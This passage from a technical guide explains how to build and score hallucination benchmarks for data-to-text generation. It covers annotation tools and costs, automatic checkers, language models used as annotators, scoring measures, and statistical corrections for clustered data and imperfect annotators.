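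Thomson and Reiter's annotators worked in Word documents, so they could send a corrected file if they ran into trouble, and they never lost work to a failed web form. But a researcher had to copy all the annotations into another program, WebAnno. Thomson and Reiter expected a custom tool to speed up the work and help annotators follow the rules.

One such tool is factgenie (Kasner, Plátek et al., 2024), free software for marking spans in generated text. It can show the source data as a table or chart with the text, and annotators select words and assign them a category. To set it up, the builder defines the categories and the number of texts per annotator, writes the instructions, hosts the program at a public web address, and directs annotators there. Data in a supported format need little more than a file path, while other formats need a short piece of code. The builder can preview the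 form before the pilot and look at annotations as they come in, which makes it easier to spot someone who marks nothing.

Tools such as doccano and Appraise collect annotations only from people, while factgenie also collects them from language models in the same format, which makes the two sets easier to compare.

Whatever the tool, annotators should see the full table and the full text on one screen. For numerical and trend claims, the form also needs fields for the relevant table cells, the calculation and the correct value. It should require annotators to mark each sentence without errors as "faithful", so that skipped sentences aren't mistaken for checked ones.

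### The cost of 1,000 sentences

Thomson and Reiter paid each annotator $8 per story, and Amazon added a 20% fee, so three annotators cost $28.80 per story. The 40 human-written reports had 556 sentences, about 14 each, so 1,000 sentences would take about 72 stories. The budget below uses the same rates, but the pilot size, the audit size and the adjudicator's pay of $40 an hour are assumptions.

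| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | 18 candidates × $8 | $144 |
| Pilot | 5 stories × 3 annotators × $8 | $120 |
| Main labelling | 72 stories × 3 annotators × $8 | $1,728 |
| Audit of about 100 sentences | 7 stories × $8 | $56 |
| Platform fee | 20% of $2,048 | $410 |
| Adjudication | 72 stories × 30 minutes × $40 an hour | $1,440 |
| Total | | $3,898 |

This comes to about $3.90 per sentence. If 5% of the sentences are hallucinated, the benchmark will contain 50 of them, at $78 each.

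The half hour of adjudication per story is too high an estimate for texts by a good generator, because the basketball stories had about 20 errors each. If annotators flag only 75 of the 1,000 sentences and each flagged sentence takes five minutes to settle, adjudication costs $250 and the total falls to about $2,700.

Dropping the third annotator from the main round would save another $690, which could pay for a larger audit. If each annotator finds 85% of the errors, two together will find 98%, compared with 94% for a majority vote among three. Two annotators and an adjudicator who reviews every flag are therefore better value than three annotators and a vote, as long as the adjudicator's decisions are reliable.

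## Labelling with programs and language models

Human labelling costs nearly $4 a sentence, so few projects can afford it for every text by every new generator. Labelling with programs or language models is far cheaper, but each method misses certain kinds of error. A benchmark builder has to know which kinds, because sentences with those errors will enter the benchmark labelled "faithful".

### Matching facts to the data

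The automatic checker that Thomson and Reiter tested on their basketball stories is based on a measure called Relation Generation, which Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*. It works in four steps:

1. Find the names and numbers in each sentence and pair every name with every number.
2. Have a trained classifier predict what each pair describes, such as a player's points or rebounds, or that the two are unrelated.
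3. Look in the game data for a record with the same name, type and number.
4. Report the share of distinct extracted facts that have a matching record.

The classifier needs no hand-made labels. Wiseman and colleagues trained it on published stories and their tables. If a name and a number in a story also occur together in the table, the record supplies the type. Sometimes several types fit. One table gives Thabo Sefolosha five assists, five rebounds and five field goals, so a "five" next to his name could mean any of them. If $T(e,m)$ is the set of types that fit name $e$ and number $m$, training minimises

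$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{e,m} \log \sum_{t \in T(e,m)} p(t \mid e, m)$$

so the classifier gets credit for choosing any type that fits. On new stories it was over 90% accurate, but it found only about 60% of the facts that the records support.

Thomson and Reiter compared an extended version of the program with their human labels. It detected 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. When it reported an error, it was right 57% of the time for numbers and 76% for names. It can't report other types of error, so it found only about a quarter of the 418 errors. Yet researchers had published Relation Generation scores above 90% for their generators. A claim that the program can't extract doesn't lower the score, so a generator may score high only because the program failed to extract the difficult claims.

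One such claim is that a player "posted a double-double", meaning that he reached double figures in exactly two of five statistics (points, rebounds, assists, blocks and steals). The phrase contains no number, and no single record confirms it, so the program would have to look up five cells and count. Thomson and Reiter note that the generators almost always misused the term. Half-time scores cause a similar problem. One story had the Toronto Raptors outscoring the Miami Heat 64-52 in the first half, but the data had points only for each quarter and for the whole game. Adding each team's points from the first two quarters would have exposed the error, but the program only looks for matching records.

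In the passenger example, each cell would be a record with the station as its name and the month as its type. The method could check sentence 1, which copies a cell, but none of the other five. Zhou and colleagues use a newer variant for time-series captions. A language model picks out the stated averages, standard deviations, minimums and maximums, and a program compares them with values calculated in advance. This variant can check only those four kinds of derived values.

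### Testing whether the data entail the sentence

Another method uses a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) applies an existing model without further training. It first uses simple templates to turn the data into sentences such as "Blue Spice is a pub" and "Blue Spice is located in the riverside."

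Suppose the generator writes that you can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area. To check for hallucinations, the program gives the model the template sentences as the first text and the generated sentence as the second. The probability of entailment is 0.11, so the sentence fails. To check for omissions, the program swaps the order and tests each fact separately. The riverside location passes with 0.97, but the fact that Blue Spice is a pub fails with 0.04.

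In the first test, the model gave "contradicts" a probability of 0.72, although the data contain nothing about children. The claim is unsupported rather than contradicted, so a builder who needs that distinction should not rely on this model to make it.

Dušek and Kasner compared the method with expert labels on restaurant descriptions. It was 97.8% accurate on texts by an early generator but only 70% accurate on texts by people, whose wording varied more. Current language models also vary their wording, so accuracy on their texts is probably closer to 70%. Typical false alarms were "cheap" for a price under £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant that was not family-friendly. In a second data set, Dušek and Kasner examined 100 cases where the program and crowdworkers disagreed, and the program was right in 42.

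For the passenger table, the templates would produce 16 sentences of the form "North carried 120,000 passengers in January." Sentence 1 follows from these almost word for word. Sentence 2 requires a division, and the test data had no claims of that kind. A builder could calculate further facts and add them as sentences, such as "South's lowest month was July", which would contradict sentence 4. But even a small table supports many such facts, so it is more practical to calculate only what the generated sentence claims.

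### Turning a claim into a query

Before large language models were available, *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) described AggChecker, a program that translates a numerical claim into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. AggChecker runs the query and passes the claim if the result rounds to the stated number. In a user study, people checked texts six times faster with AggChecker than with ordinary query tools.

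Translating a claim into a query is the hard part. One newspaper article said that one lifetime ban in American football had been for gambling. AggChecker's candidate queries included a count of indefinite gambling bans, which gives 1, and a count of all gambling suspensions, which gives 5. It ranked the first higher partly because the result matched the article. This makes sense for newspapers, where most claims are true, but it is riskier for generated text, because a false number may match the result of the wrong query.

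A language model can now write the query itself. Suppose the passenger data are in a table called `traffic`, with one row for each station and month. For sentence 2, "North's traffic rose 24% from January to August," a correct query is:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * (b.passengers - a.passengers) / a.passengers
FROM traffic a JOIN traffic b ON a.station = b.station
WHERE a.station = 'North' AND a.month = 'Jan' AND b.month = 'Aug';
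```

The result is 24.17, so the sentence passes the rounding rule. For sentence 4, "South was at its lowest in August," the query has to find the minimum:

```sql
SELECT month, passengers FROM traffic
WHERE station = 'South' AND passengers =
  (SELECT MIN(passengers) FROM traffic WHERE station = 'South');
```

The result is July, with 92, so the sentence is contradicted. Small mistakes in either query can change the outcome.

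| Sentence | Mistake in the translation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Divides by the August figure | 19.5% | Hallucinated (wrong) |
| 2 | Divides two whole numbers before multiplying by 100, which many databases round down to zero | 0% | Hallucinated (wrong) |
| 4 | Compares August only with January | 93 is below 98 | Faithful (wrong) |
| 4 | Treats the figures as text, so "101" sorts before "92" | March is the lowest month | Hallucinated (right, but with the wrong correction) |

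The third mistake does the most damage if people review only the flagged sentences, because they will never see it. Builders should therefore store the query and its result with every label, and have someone read a sample of the queries behind the "faithful" labels.

A query that runs without an error may still answer the wrong question. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models check about 1,000 claims by querying databases that averaged 4.6 million records. GPT-5 mini did best, judging 82.7% of claims correctly, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 80.9%. Their queries ran successfully 93% and 99% of the time, respectively, and failed queries were as common when the models judged a claim correctly as when they did not. Most of the mistakes must therefore have come from choosing the wrong query or misreading its result. GPT-5 mini also rejected a quarter of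 the claims that the data supported, and a benchmark using its labels would record those claims as hallucinated. These were small, cheap models working on far more data than a typical generated text describes, so a strong model with one small table should do better.

### Where code helps

*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared code with plain reasoning. The table shows the percentage of claims that GPT-4o judged correctly with a simple prompt.

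| Method | Claims about Wikipedia tables | Claims from computer science papers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 73.2 | 65.0 |
| Written reasoning | 87.8 | 69.2 |
| SQL queries | 90.0 | 64.1 |
| Python programs | 90.2 | 63.4 |

On the Wikipedia tables, reasoning and code were both far better than an immediate answer. Code's lead of about two points over reasoning could be chance, since the test had only 400 claims. On the scientific claims, code did worse than reasoning. Of 20 examined errors that another model, Qwen3-32B, made with Python on these claims, 14 were at least partly due to the claim or its label. Some claims used undefined words such as "significance", some needed information that was not in the table, and some had the wrong label. The Python programs also tended to compare numbers too strictly, and the model often retyped table cells into the program and made copying mistakes.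 A builder can prevent the copying mistakes by loading the table from a file, and the overly strict comparisons by supplying the tolerance rule as a ready-made function.

For time series, the case for code is stronger. *TimeSage-MT* (2026) compared the two approaches on 100 tasks, and code did better at every level of difficulty. It also found that without code, even leading models often made up statistics.

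Code can't supply a missing rule or missing data. To label "North grew steadily", the model has to choose a threshold unless the prompt contains one. For "South declined slightly because of roadworks", a query can confirm the decline, but the table has no column for causes. The prompt in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* handles this well by requiring the model to answer "not enough info", never "refute", when the data needed for a claim are missing. In *CRAFT* (2026), by contrast, the model is told in a question-answering prompt that the table is sufficient and that it must not abstain. Reusing that wording for labelling would force a yes or no on the roadworks claim.

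High scores on some tests are also weak evidence that a system can detect claims the data neither supports nor refutes. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) used a team of language-model agents that search databases and reached 94.3% on TabFact, a well-known set of claims about Wikipedia tables. But TabFact labels claims only as supported or refuted.

Instructions can be equally decisive for trend claims, since a builder who reuses a prompt also adopts its definition of an error. *LLaTiSA* (2026) instructs a model to accept any plausible description of a pattern and to reject one only if the direction is wrong, a brief fluctuation is described as the trend of the whole series, or the text invents a cycle. "South declined steadily" would probably pass, although it fails the steadiness rule given earlier. The same prompt treats a cause as plausible if it fits the movement of the data, so the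 claim about roadworks might pass too.

### Language models as annotators

The simplest automatic method is to give a language model the data, the text and the annotation guidelines, and have it mark the errors. Kasner and colleagues tested this on 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Six models each marked error spans in every text, using the same guidelines and categories as the crowdworkers. For each error, the model had to give a reason, copy the wrong words and choose a category. A program then located the copied words in the text.

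Of 230 prospective crowdworkers who took a qualification test, 50 passed and 45 took part. The table compares the models with these crowdworkers. F1 here measures how much the marked characters overlap, and it is lower if the categories also have to match.

| Model | F1, same category | F1, any category | Errors marked per text | Texts with at least one error marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 93% |
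| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 56% |
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 | 2.1 | 71% |

The crowdworkers marked at least one error in 71% of the texts. The models' scores look poor, but the crowdworkers did not agree closely with each other either. On the 475 texts with two human annotators, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between the two people. The last column matters more for anyone who wants an error rate, because the share of the same texts marked with an error ranges from 56% to 95% depending on the model. A builder can't publish such a figure without measuring the annotator's own mistakes.

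The researchers then judged a sample of annotations without knowing which model had made them. They considered 49.5% of the models' annotations fully correct, compared with 45.3% of the crowdworkers'. The 49.5% also includes annotations from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. For data-to-text alone, 52 of 108 model annotations (48%) and 49 of 108 crowdworker annotations (45%) were correct, which is no real difference. The sample had equal numbers from each error category, so neither figure is the precision over all annotations.

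The differences between the models were much larger. The researchers judged two of the 54 annotations from DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini, which reason at length before answering, to be plainly incorrect, compared with 24 of 54 from the other three models. The remaining annotations were partly correct, in the wrong category or impossible to decide.

Some of the models' mistakes, such as marking rounded values as misleading, came from gaps in the guidelines. Others came from misreading the data, as when a model wrote that a forecast had no wind speeds although the data included them. Occasionally a model marked a passage as an error but gave the reason that the passage agreed with the data. A program could discard these contradictory annotations by having a second model compare each reason with its label.

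In a preliminary test on 84 texts, removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt cut Llama's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek's from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five worked examples helped Llama but made DeepSeek worse. Kasner and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model detailed guidelines without examples and checking its labels against a sample that experts have labelled.

Annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini, compared with about $500 with crowdworkers, and o3-mini took 22 seconds per text instead of about two minutes. These prices exclude the expert sample, which a builder needs for either kind of annotator.

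All six models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably stronger. A more recent comparison, by Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) in *TSQueryBench*, again used mostly small or older models. They created 500 artificial time series of 100 to 500 values and used rules to write three explanations of each: one correct, one with altered numbers and one wrong. The models had to classify each explanation from the raw numbers, without running code.

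Accuracy ranged from 29% for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 33% expected from guessing, to 72% for Qwen3 8B. Even the best model mislabelled 28% of explanations, which is too many for annotating a benchmark. Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models are reliable judges, mainly because the models were better at judging explanations than at writing them. That comparison favours judging, because guessing gets a third of the judgements right but doesn't help a model write an explanation. The study is better evidence for giving the model calculated values than for letting it read hundreds of numbers.

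### A model proposes, a person decides

Models and people miss different errors. In Kasner and colleagues' study, crowdworkers marked only about half of the characters in the model annotations that the researchers judged correct, even when differences in category are ignored. This suggests that a model could find errors that people overlooked, provided a person rejects its false alarms.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, used this procedure to improve an existing set of labelled news summaries. They started with 1,150 summaries that people had labelled inconsistent with their source and 500 labelled consistent. They rewrote the old explanations as lists of separate errors and removed summaries that were almost entirely made up, which left 1,627 errors. They then had GPT-4o suggest as many further errors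 as possible, and reviewed every suggestion themselves.

The number of recorded errors rose by 31%, to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries labelled consistent, 128 turned out to contain errors. On a benchmark that used the old labels, a detector would have lost points for finding those errors.

The reviewers could not settle some suggestions. For example, one summary called an accident "serious", while the source said only that the injured needed hospital treatment. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 summaries for such reasons, leaving 1,405. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but the benchmark easier than real text. Marking these cases as borderline would have kept them available.

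The procedure saves less labour than the model's low price might suggest. At the rates in Kasner and colleagues' study, o3-mini would annotate 1,000 sentences, in 200 texts of five sentences each, for less than a dollar and mark about 300 errors. If a person needs one minute to check each error, the review takes five hours, compared with about seven for one crowdworker to annotate the texts from scratch. The saving grows as generators improve, because the model marks fewer errors for a person to check.

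### Anchoring and shared blind spots

A reviewer who first sees an error suggested by a model may be inclined to accept it. This anchoring can also make reviewers less likely to look for other errors. The risk was considerable in the study of summaries, because the prompt described every summary as containing errors, including the 500 that people had labelled consistent. Two people independently reviewed the suggestions for 150 summaries, with a kappa of 0.73, but their agreement could partly reflect a shared tendency to accept the suggestions they both saw.

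A builder can measure anchoring by mixing in false suggestions. If reviewers accept 10 out of 100 suggestions known to be false, they are probably accepting about a tenth of the model's false alarms too. To test whether reviewers miss errors that the model didn't suggest, the builder can plant errors in some texts and leave them off the list of suggestions. The safest order is for people to annotate first and see the model's suggestions afterwards. This costs more, but the suggestions can then only add to what people found.

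People who see only the suggestions will also miss whatever the model misses. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that GPT-4o had missed, and 102 of them were true statements that the source did not support. For example, a summary may name the asteroid Ryugu when the source mentions only "an asteroid". When the researchers replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o detected 88% of the false details. It was evidently using its own knowledge, and so applying the world standard when the instructions called for the source-data standard.

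The same thing could happen when a generator adds the correct release year to a phone description. One remedy is to replace real names with invented ones in both the data and the text before the model annotates them. The model then can't recognise the phone and has to check the text against the record alone.

Labelling with a model from the same family as the generator adds a further risk, because language models tend to rate their own output more highly and related models may make the same mistake, such as dividing by the wrong month's figure. Theologitis and colleagues had GPT-5 write the claims for their benchmark, so they excluded all OpenAI models from the panel that checked them and used models from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral. They removed any claim that at least one model rejected, which was about 14% of the claims. In a hand-checked sample of 150 claims, the panel caught all four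 faulty ones, but four are too few to show how many it would miss.

Discarding disputed claims works when a model can write as many new ones as needed. In a benchmark of natural errors, discarding them would remove the hardest sentences and distort the hallucination rate, so a person should decide those cases. In Kasner and colleagues' study, the model families used for writing and annotation overlapped, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote some of the texts they later annotated. Both marked errors in over 90% of the texts, so they were not lenient overall. But that figure combines their own texts with those of other generators. To detect favouritism, a builder has to compare the models' annotations with human labels separately for each group.

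## Scoring the models that write the texts

Once every sentence has a label, a builder can score the generators. Researchers use four main scores. The table shows each one for the six passenger sentences, with unsupported claims counted as errors and "steadily" accepted as correct.

| Score | Calculation | Passenger example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Hallucinated sentences / all sentences | 3 / 6 = 50% |
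| Errors per sentence | Errors / all sentences | 3 / 6 = 0.50 |
| Share of texts with any error | Texts with at least one error / all texts | 1 / 1 = 100% |
| Rate by claim type | Wrong trend claims / trend claims made | 1 / 3 = 33% |

The trend claims are sentence 3, sentence 4 and the first half of sentence 6. Only sentence 4 is wrong.

The hallucination rate is the best headline figure because it doesn't depend on how annotators count several errors in one sentence. Errors per sentence is a better measure of how much correction a text needs. The share of texts with any error matters most to a publisher who would have to withdraw a whole text, but it rises with text length. The rate by claim type shows developers what to fix, but to calculate it, annotators have to count the correct trend claims too.

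### One text, three rates

All four scores depend on what the benchmark counts as an error. Here are the six sentences under three increasingly strict conventions.

| Sentence | Contradictions only | Plus unsupported claims | Plus the strict rule for "steadily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 149,000 in August | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| 2. Rose 24% | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| 3. Grew steadily | Faithful | Faithful | Hallucinated |
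| 4. Lowest in August | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 5. Nearly twice as many | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 6. Because of roadworks | Faithful | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Trend claims wrong | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The effect can be much larger in real data. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, GPT-5.1 checked 100 phone descriptions written by GPT-4.1 for errors. It found a contradicted claim in 1% of them and an unsupported claim in 57%, so GPT-4.1's error rate depends almost entirely on whether unsupported claims count as errors.

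*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a benchmark in which language models look for insights in data such as company filings, defines hallucination more narrowly. Its hallucination rate counts only claims that are true but don't follow from the data, because it is meant to test whether the models relied on memory. In a sample of 1,850 insights from recent models, the rate was zero for most models and below 5% for the rest. Since the rate excludes false claims, this doesn't show that the models rarely made errors. In the company filings, the models often attributed a financial change to a real event, such as an acquisition, when the data didn't support it as the cause, which is the same kind of error as the roadworks claim.

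### Why errors per sentence can exceed 1

For the ChartInsighter benchmark of chart summaries, Wang and colleagues divided the number of errors by the number of sentences. They also reported how many sentences described values or trends, and had six people rate the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Generator | Errors per sentence | Sentences about values or trends | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL2NL | 1.63 | 33% | 1.70 |
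| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 74% | 2.86 |
| ChartInsighter | 0.14 | 75% | 3.79 |

VL2NL's score exceeds 1 because one sentence can contain several errors. Omissions also count as errors, and they were VL2NL's most common kind because it does not describe trends. A three-sentence summary that makes no false claims but leaves out four important turns would score 1.33.

These scores can't be converted into hallucination rates. A score of 0.48 could mean one error in each of 48% of the sentences, or three errors in each of 16%. The score also depends on how many sentences describe things like the chart's title and axes. Wang and colleagues found no errors in such descriptions in their pilot study, so a generator could lower its score by adding more of them.

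Errors per text depend on length, as the comparison of Mistral and Llama 2 showed. Two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote the same 100 weather forecasts in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*.

| Version | Errors per text | Texts with any error | Average length (tokens) | Errors per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.10 | 99% | 126 | 4.8 |
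| With extra training on data-to-text examples | 16.66 | 96% | 767 | 2.2 |

The retrained version is much worse by errors per text but better by the other two measures. Its forecasts varied enormously in length, so a few very long ones probably account for many of its errors. If a builder reports only one measure, that choice determines which version ranks higher.

### Accuracy and coverage

A generator can lower its hallucination rate by writing little, or by copying values without drawing conclusions. Suppose one writes: "North carried 120,000 passengers in January and 149,000 in August. South carried 98,000 in January and 93,000 in August." Its hallucination rate is 0%, but readers have to work out that North's passenger numbers rose and South's fell.

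Real generators also write this way. The same cross-domain study trained small models on texts written by larger ones. One of the small models described a series on Covid-19 vaccination in Thailand in a single sentence, writing that the number of people vaccinated per hundred rose from 0.0 in February 2021 to 79.51 in September 2022. This is correct, but it leaves out that most of the rise came in 2021 and that the figure barely moved after March 2022. On the health series, this model made 0.36 errors per text, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4.1. Some of its lead may come from saying less. The researchers compared its coverage with that of three other systems, but not with GPT-4.1's.

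Another experiment in the study shows the trade-off more directly. The researchers trained the larger Qwen3-32B on either restaurant descriptions or a broader set of texts about encyclopedia facts. GPT-5.1 then counted the errors and scored coverage from 1 to 5.

| Task | Errors per text: restaurant training | Errors per text: broad training | Coverage: restaurant training | Coverage: broad training |
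|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey | 0.00 | 0.02 | 2.56 | 3.99 |
| Phones | 0.39 | 0.65 | 2.43 | 3.23 |
| Health series | 0.90 | 0.43 | 2.18 | 3.41 |

The restaurant version left out more on hockey, phones and the health series. It made fewer errors on hockey and phones but twice as many on the health series, so saying less doesn't guarantee accuracy. Copying values from the data doesn't guarantee it either. One forecast in the study gives 7.46°C and overcast clouds for 4 January, but the record has that reading for the evening of 3 January.

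Language models can score coverage, but they have to pick out the important facts. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed fairly well on descriptions of Wikidata entries, where every fact counted (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74), and poorly on hockey summaries (0.28). A list of required facts avoids much of this disagreement. The text that only copies values covers neither of the two facts suggested earlier for the passenger table. A fact should count as covered only if the text states it correctly. The builder can then report the hallucination rate together with the share of required facts covered, the number of sentences per text and the number of trend claims per text.

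### Sentences from one chart are not independent

Suppose annotators find 45 hallucinated sentences among 900, and the 900 sentences describe 75 charts, with 12 sentences each. The hallucination rate $h$ is 5%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$h \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{N}} = 5\% \pm 1.4\%$$

or 3.6% to 6.4%. This formula assumes that the sentences are independent. But if a generator confuses two lines in a chart, several of its sentences about that chart will be wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about reading tests with several questions on one passage, and recommends standard errors that take the groups into account.

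A quick way to do this is the design effect, which survey researchers use and which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation. If each chart has $n$ sentences and the correlation between labels within a chart is $\rho$, the design effect is

$$1 + \rho(n-1) = 1 + 0.1 \times 11 = 2.1$$

for a correlation of 0.1. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.1, which widens the interval to between 2.9% and 7.1%. The 900 sentences are worth only about 430 independent ones.

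Once the labels exist, nobody has to guess the correlation. If chart $c$ has $n_c$ sentences and $e_c$ of them are hallucinated, the clustered standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c (e_c - h\,n_c)^2}$$

Suppose that 51 charts have no hallucinated sentences, 13 have one, 5 have two, 2 have three and 4 have four. The sum is 88, the standard error is 1.04 percentage points, and the interval runs from 3.0% to 7.0%. Four charts account for 16 of the 45 hallucinated sentences, so it would be worth finding out what those charts have in common.

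With few charts, these intervals are too narrow. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formulas, including the clustered ones, fail on small samples, and proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own error rate. Under the usual formulas, a generator with no errors in 100 sentences would get an interval from 0% to 0%.

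### Correcting for an imperfect annotator

The calculations so far assume that every label is right. If a language model labelled the sentences, the builder also needs the model's sensitivity (its recall on hallucinated sentences) and specificity (the share of faithful sentences it passes). The builder can estimate both from a sample that experts have labelled.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Let $\theta$ be the true hallucination rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The annotator flags a share $p$ of all sentences, made up of correct flags and false alarms:

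$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the annotator flags 12% of sentences and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, then

$$\theta = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} = 9.3\%$$

Of 1,000 sentences, about 93 are hallucinated, and the annotator flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 faithful ones, which makes 120 flags in total.

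The result depends heavily on the specificity. A specificity of 0.93 would give an estimate of 6.8%, and 0.97 would give 11.7%. The confidence interval therefore has to account for the uncertainty in the expert sample, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Suppose the 12% comes from 1,000 independent sentences, and the expert sample has 100 hallucinated and 400 faithful ones. The interval for the true rate is then about 5% to 13%. Without correction, the interval would be 10% to 14%, which excludes the best estimate of 9.3%.

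*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer reviews, shows how to calculate an interval that also accounts for grouped data. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program draws papers at random with replacement, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applies the formula. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For a data-to-text benchmark, the program would draw charts or tables instead of papers.

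The correction doesn't work well for very accurate generators. With a specificity of 0.95, the annotator flags 5% of sentences even if all are faithful. If it flags only 4%, the formula gives a negative rate, which the peer-review study would set to zero. That result means the errors are too rare for this annotator to measure, so a person should check the flagged sentences.

Using the same correction for every generator can also distort comparisons between them, a risk that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses. Suppose two generators both have a true rate of 10%, but the annotator's specificity is 0.95 on the first generator's texts and only 0.90 on the second's, which use more varied wording. The annotator flags 12.5% of the first generator's sentences and 17% of the second's. If the builder uses 0.95 for both, the corrected rates are 10% and 16%, so the correction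 widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 6. The expert sample should therefore include enough sentences from each generator to estimate the annotator's error rates on each one separately.

### From a sentence to a whole report

The formula for long sentences also works for whole reports. At a hallucination rate of 5%, the chance that a report of 20 independent sentences contains at least one hallucinated sentence is

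$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

To keep this chance at 5%, the rate per sentence would have to be about 0.26%.

Clustering again lowers the chance that a report contains an error. If all 20 sentences describe one chart and the correlation is 0.1, that chance is about 42% under the Bayesian model mentioned above. A publisher should therefore measure the share of reports with an error directly, on reports of the usual length.

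### Error rates in recent studies

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, from August 2026, has some of the most detailed recent results. The table shows the share of texts for the Quintd-1 test records in which a language model marked at least one error, counting misleading and badly written passages as errors.

| Task | GPT-4.1, annotated by GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-32B, annotated by GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-32B, annotated by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
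|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata descriptions | 11% | 33% | 40% |
| Ice hockey | 26% | 47% | 33% |
| Weather | 49% | 92% | 97% |
| Phones | 57% | 34% | 10% |
| Health series | 38% | 61% | 79% |

The choice of annotator can greatly change a comparison between models. GPT-5.1 found errors in nearly the same share of the phone texts by Qwen3-32B (34%) and by the version with broad extra training (36%). Gemini found errors in 10% and 45%, respectively. Only GPT-5.1 annotated GPT-4.1's texts, and both models come from the same company, so GPT-4.1's results may be too favourable.

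Three of the researchers also marked errors in 240 texts, written by four systems from 12 records per task. The next table gives the average number of errors that people and models marked in these texts.

| Task | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata descriptions | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Ice hockey | 1.65 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| Weather | 2.44 | 4.25 | 5.96 |
| Phones | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
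| Health series | 1.46 | 2.02 | 2.25 |

The study concludes that GPT-5.1 reliably reproduces the human ranking of the systems, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.94 depending on the task, but each correlation is based on only four systems. The correlation was highest on weather, yet GPT-5.1 marked 1.7 times as many errors there as people did. Its scores are therefore more useful for ranking systems than for estimating how many errors the texts contain.

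The small trained models ranked first overall in the human annotation, but their lead over their much larger teacher models is doubtful. The plain averages are almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.79 errors per text, and the researchers deliberately chose records on which the larger models had made errors. This choice gave them a good mix of error types but put the larger models at a disadvantage. It also means that the human counts can't be used to estimate error rates for the full test set.

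*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models and shows how well sentence-level hallucination rates can distinguish one model from another. People labelled about 93,000 sentences from image captions written by ten models.

| Captioning model | Sentences | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,228 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,483 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12,790 | 8.2% |
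| Llama 4 | 14,800 | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15,170 | 19.1% |
| ShareGPT | 17,610 | 26.6% |

The gap between GPT-5 and ShareGPT is far too large to be due to chance. The 1.1-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could be, since its margin of error is about 1.5 points even if the sentences are treated as independent. Label errors also matter at this level. Saito and colleagues checked 539 sentences and found that 3% of the labels were wrong, which is nearly half of GPT-5's rate. The rates also leave out sentences that annotators could not judge, such as those about smells or wind. A data-to-text benchmark that counts unsupported claims would include similar cases, so its rates are not comparable with these.

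### Other domains, prompts and runs

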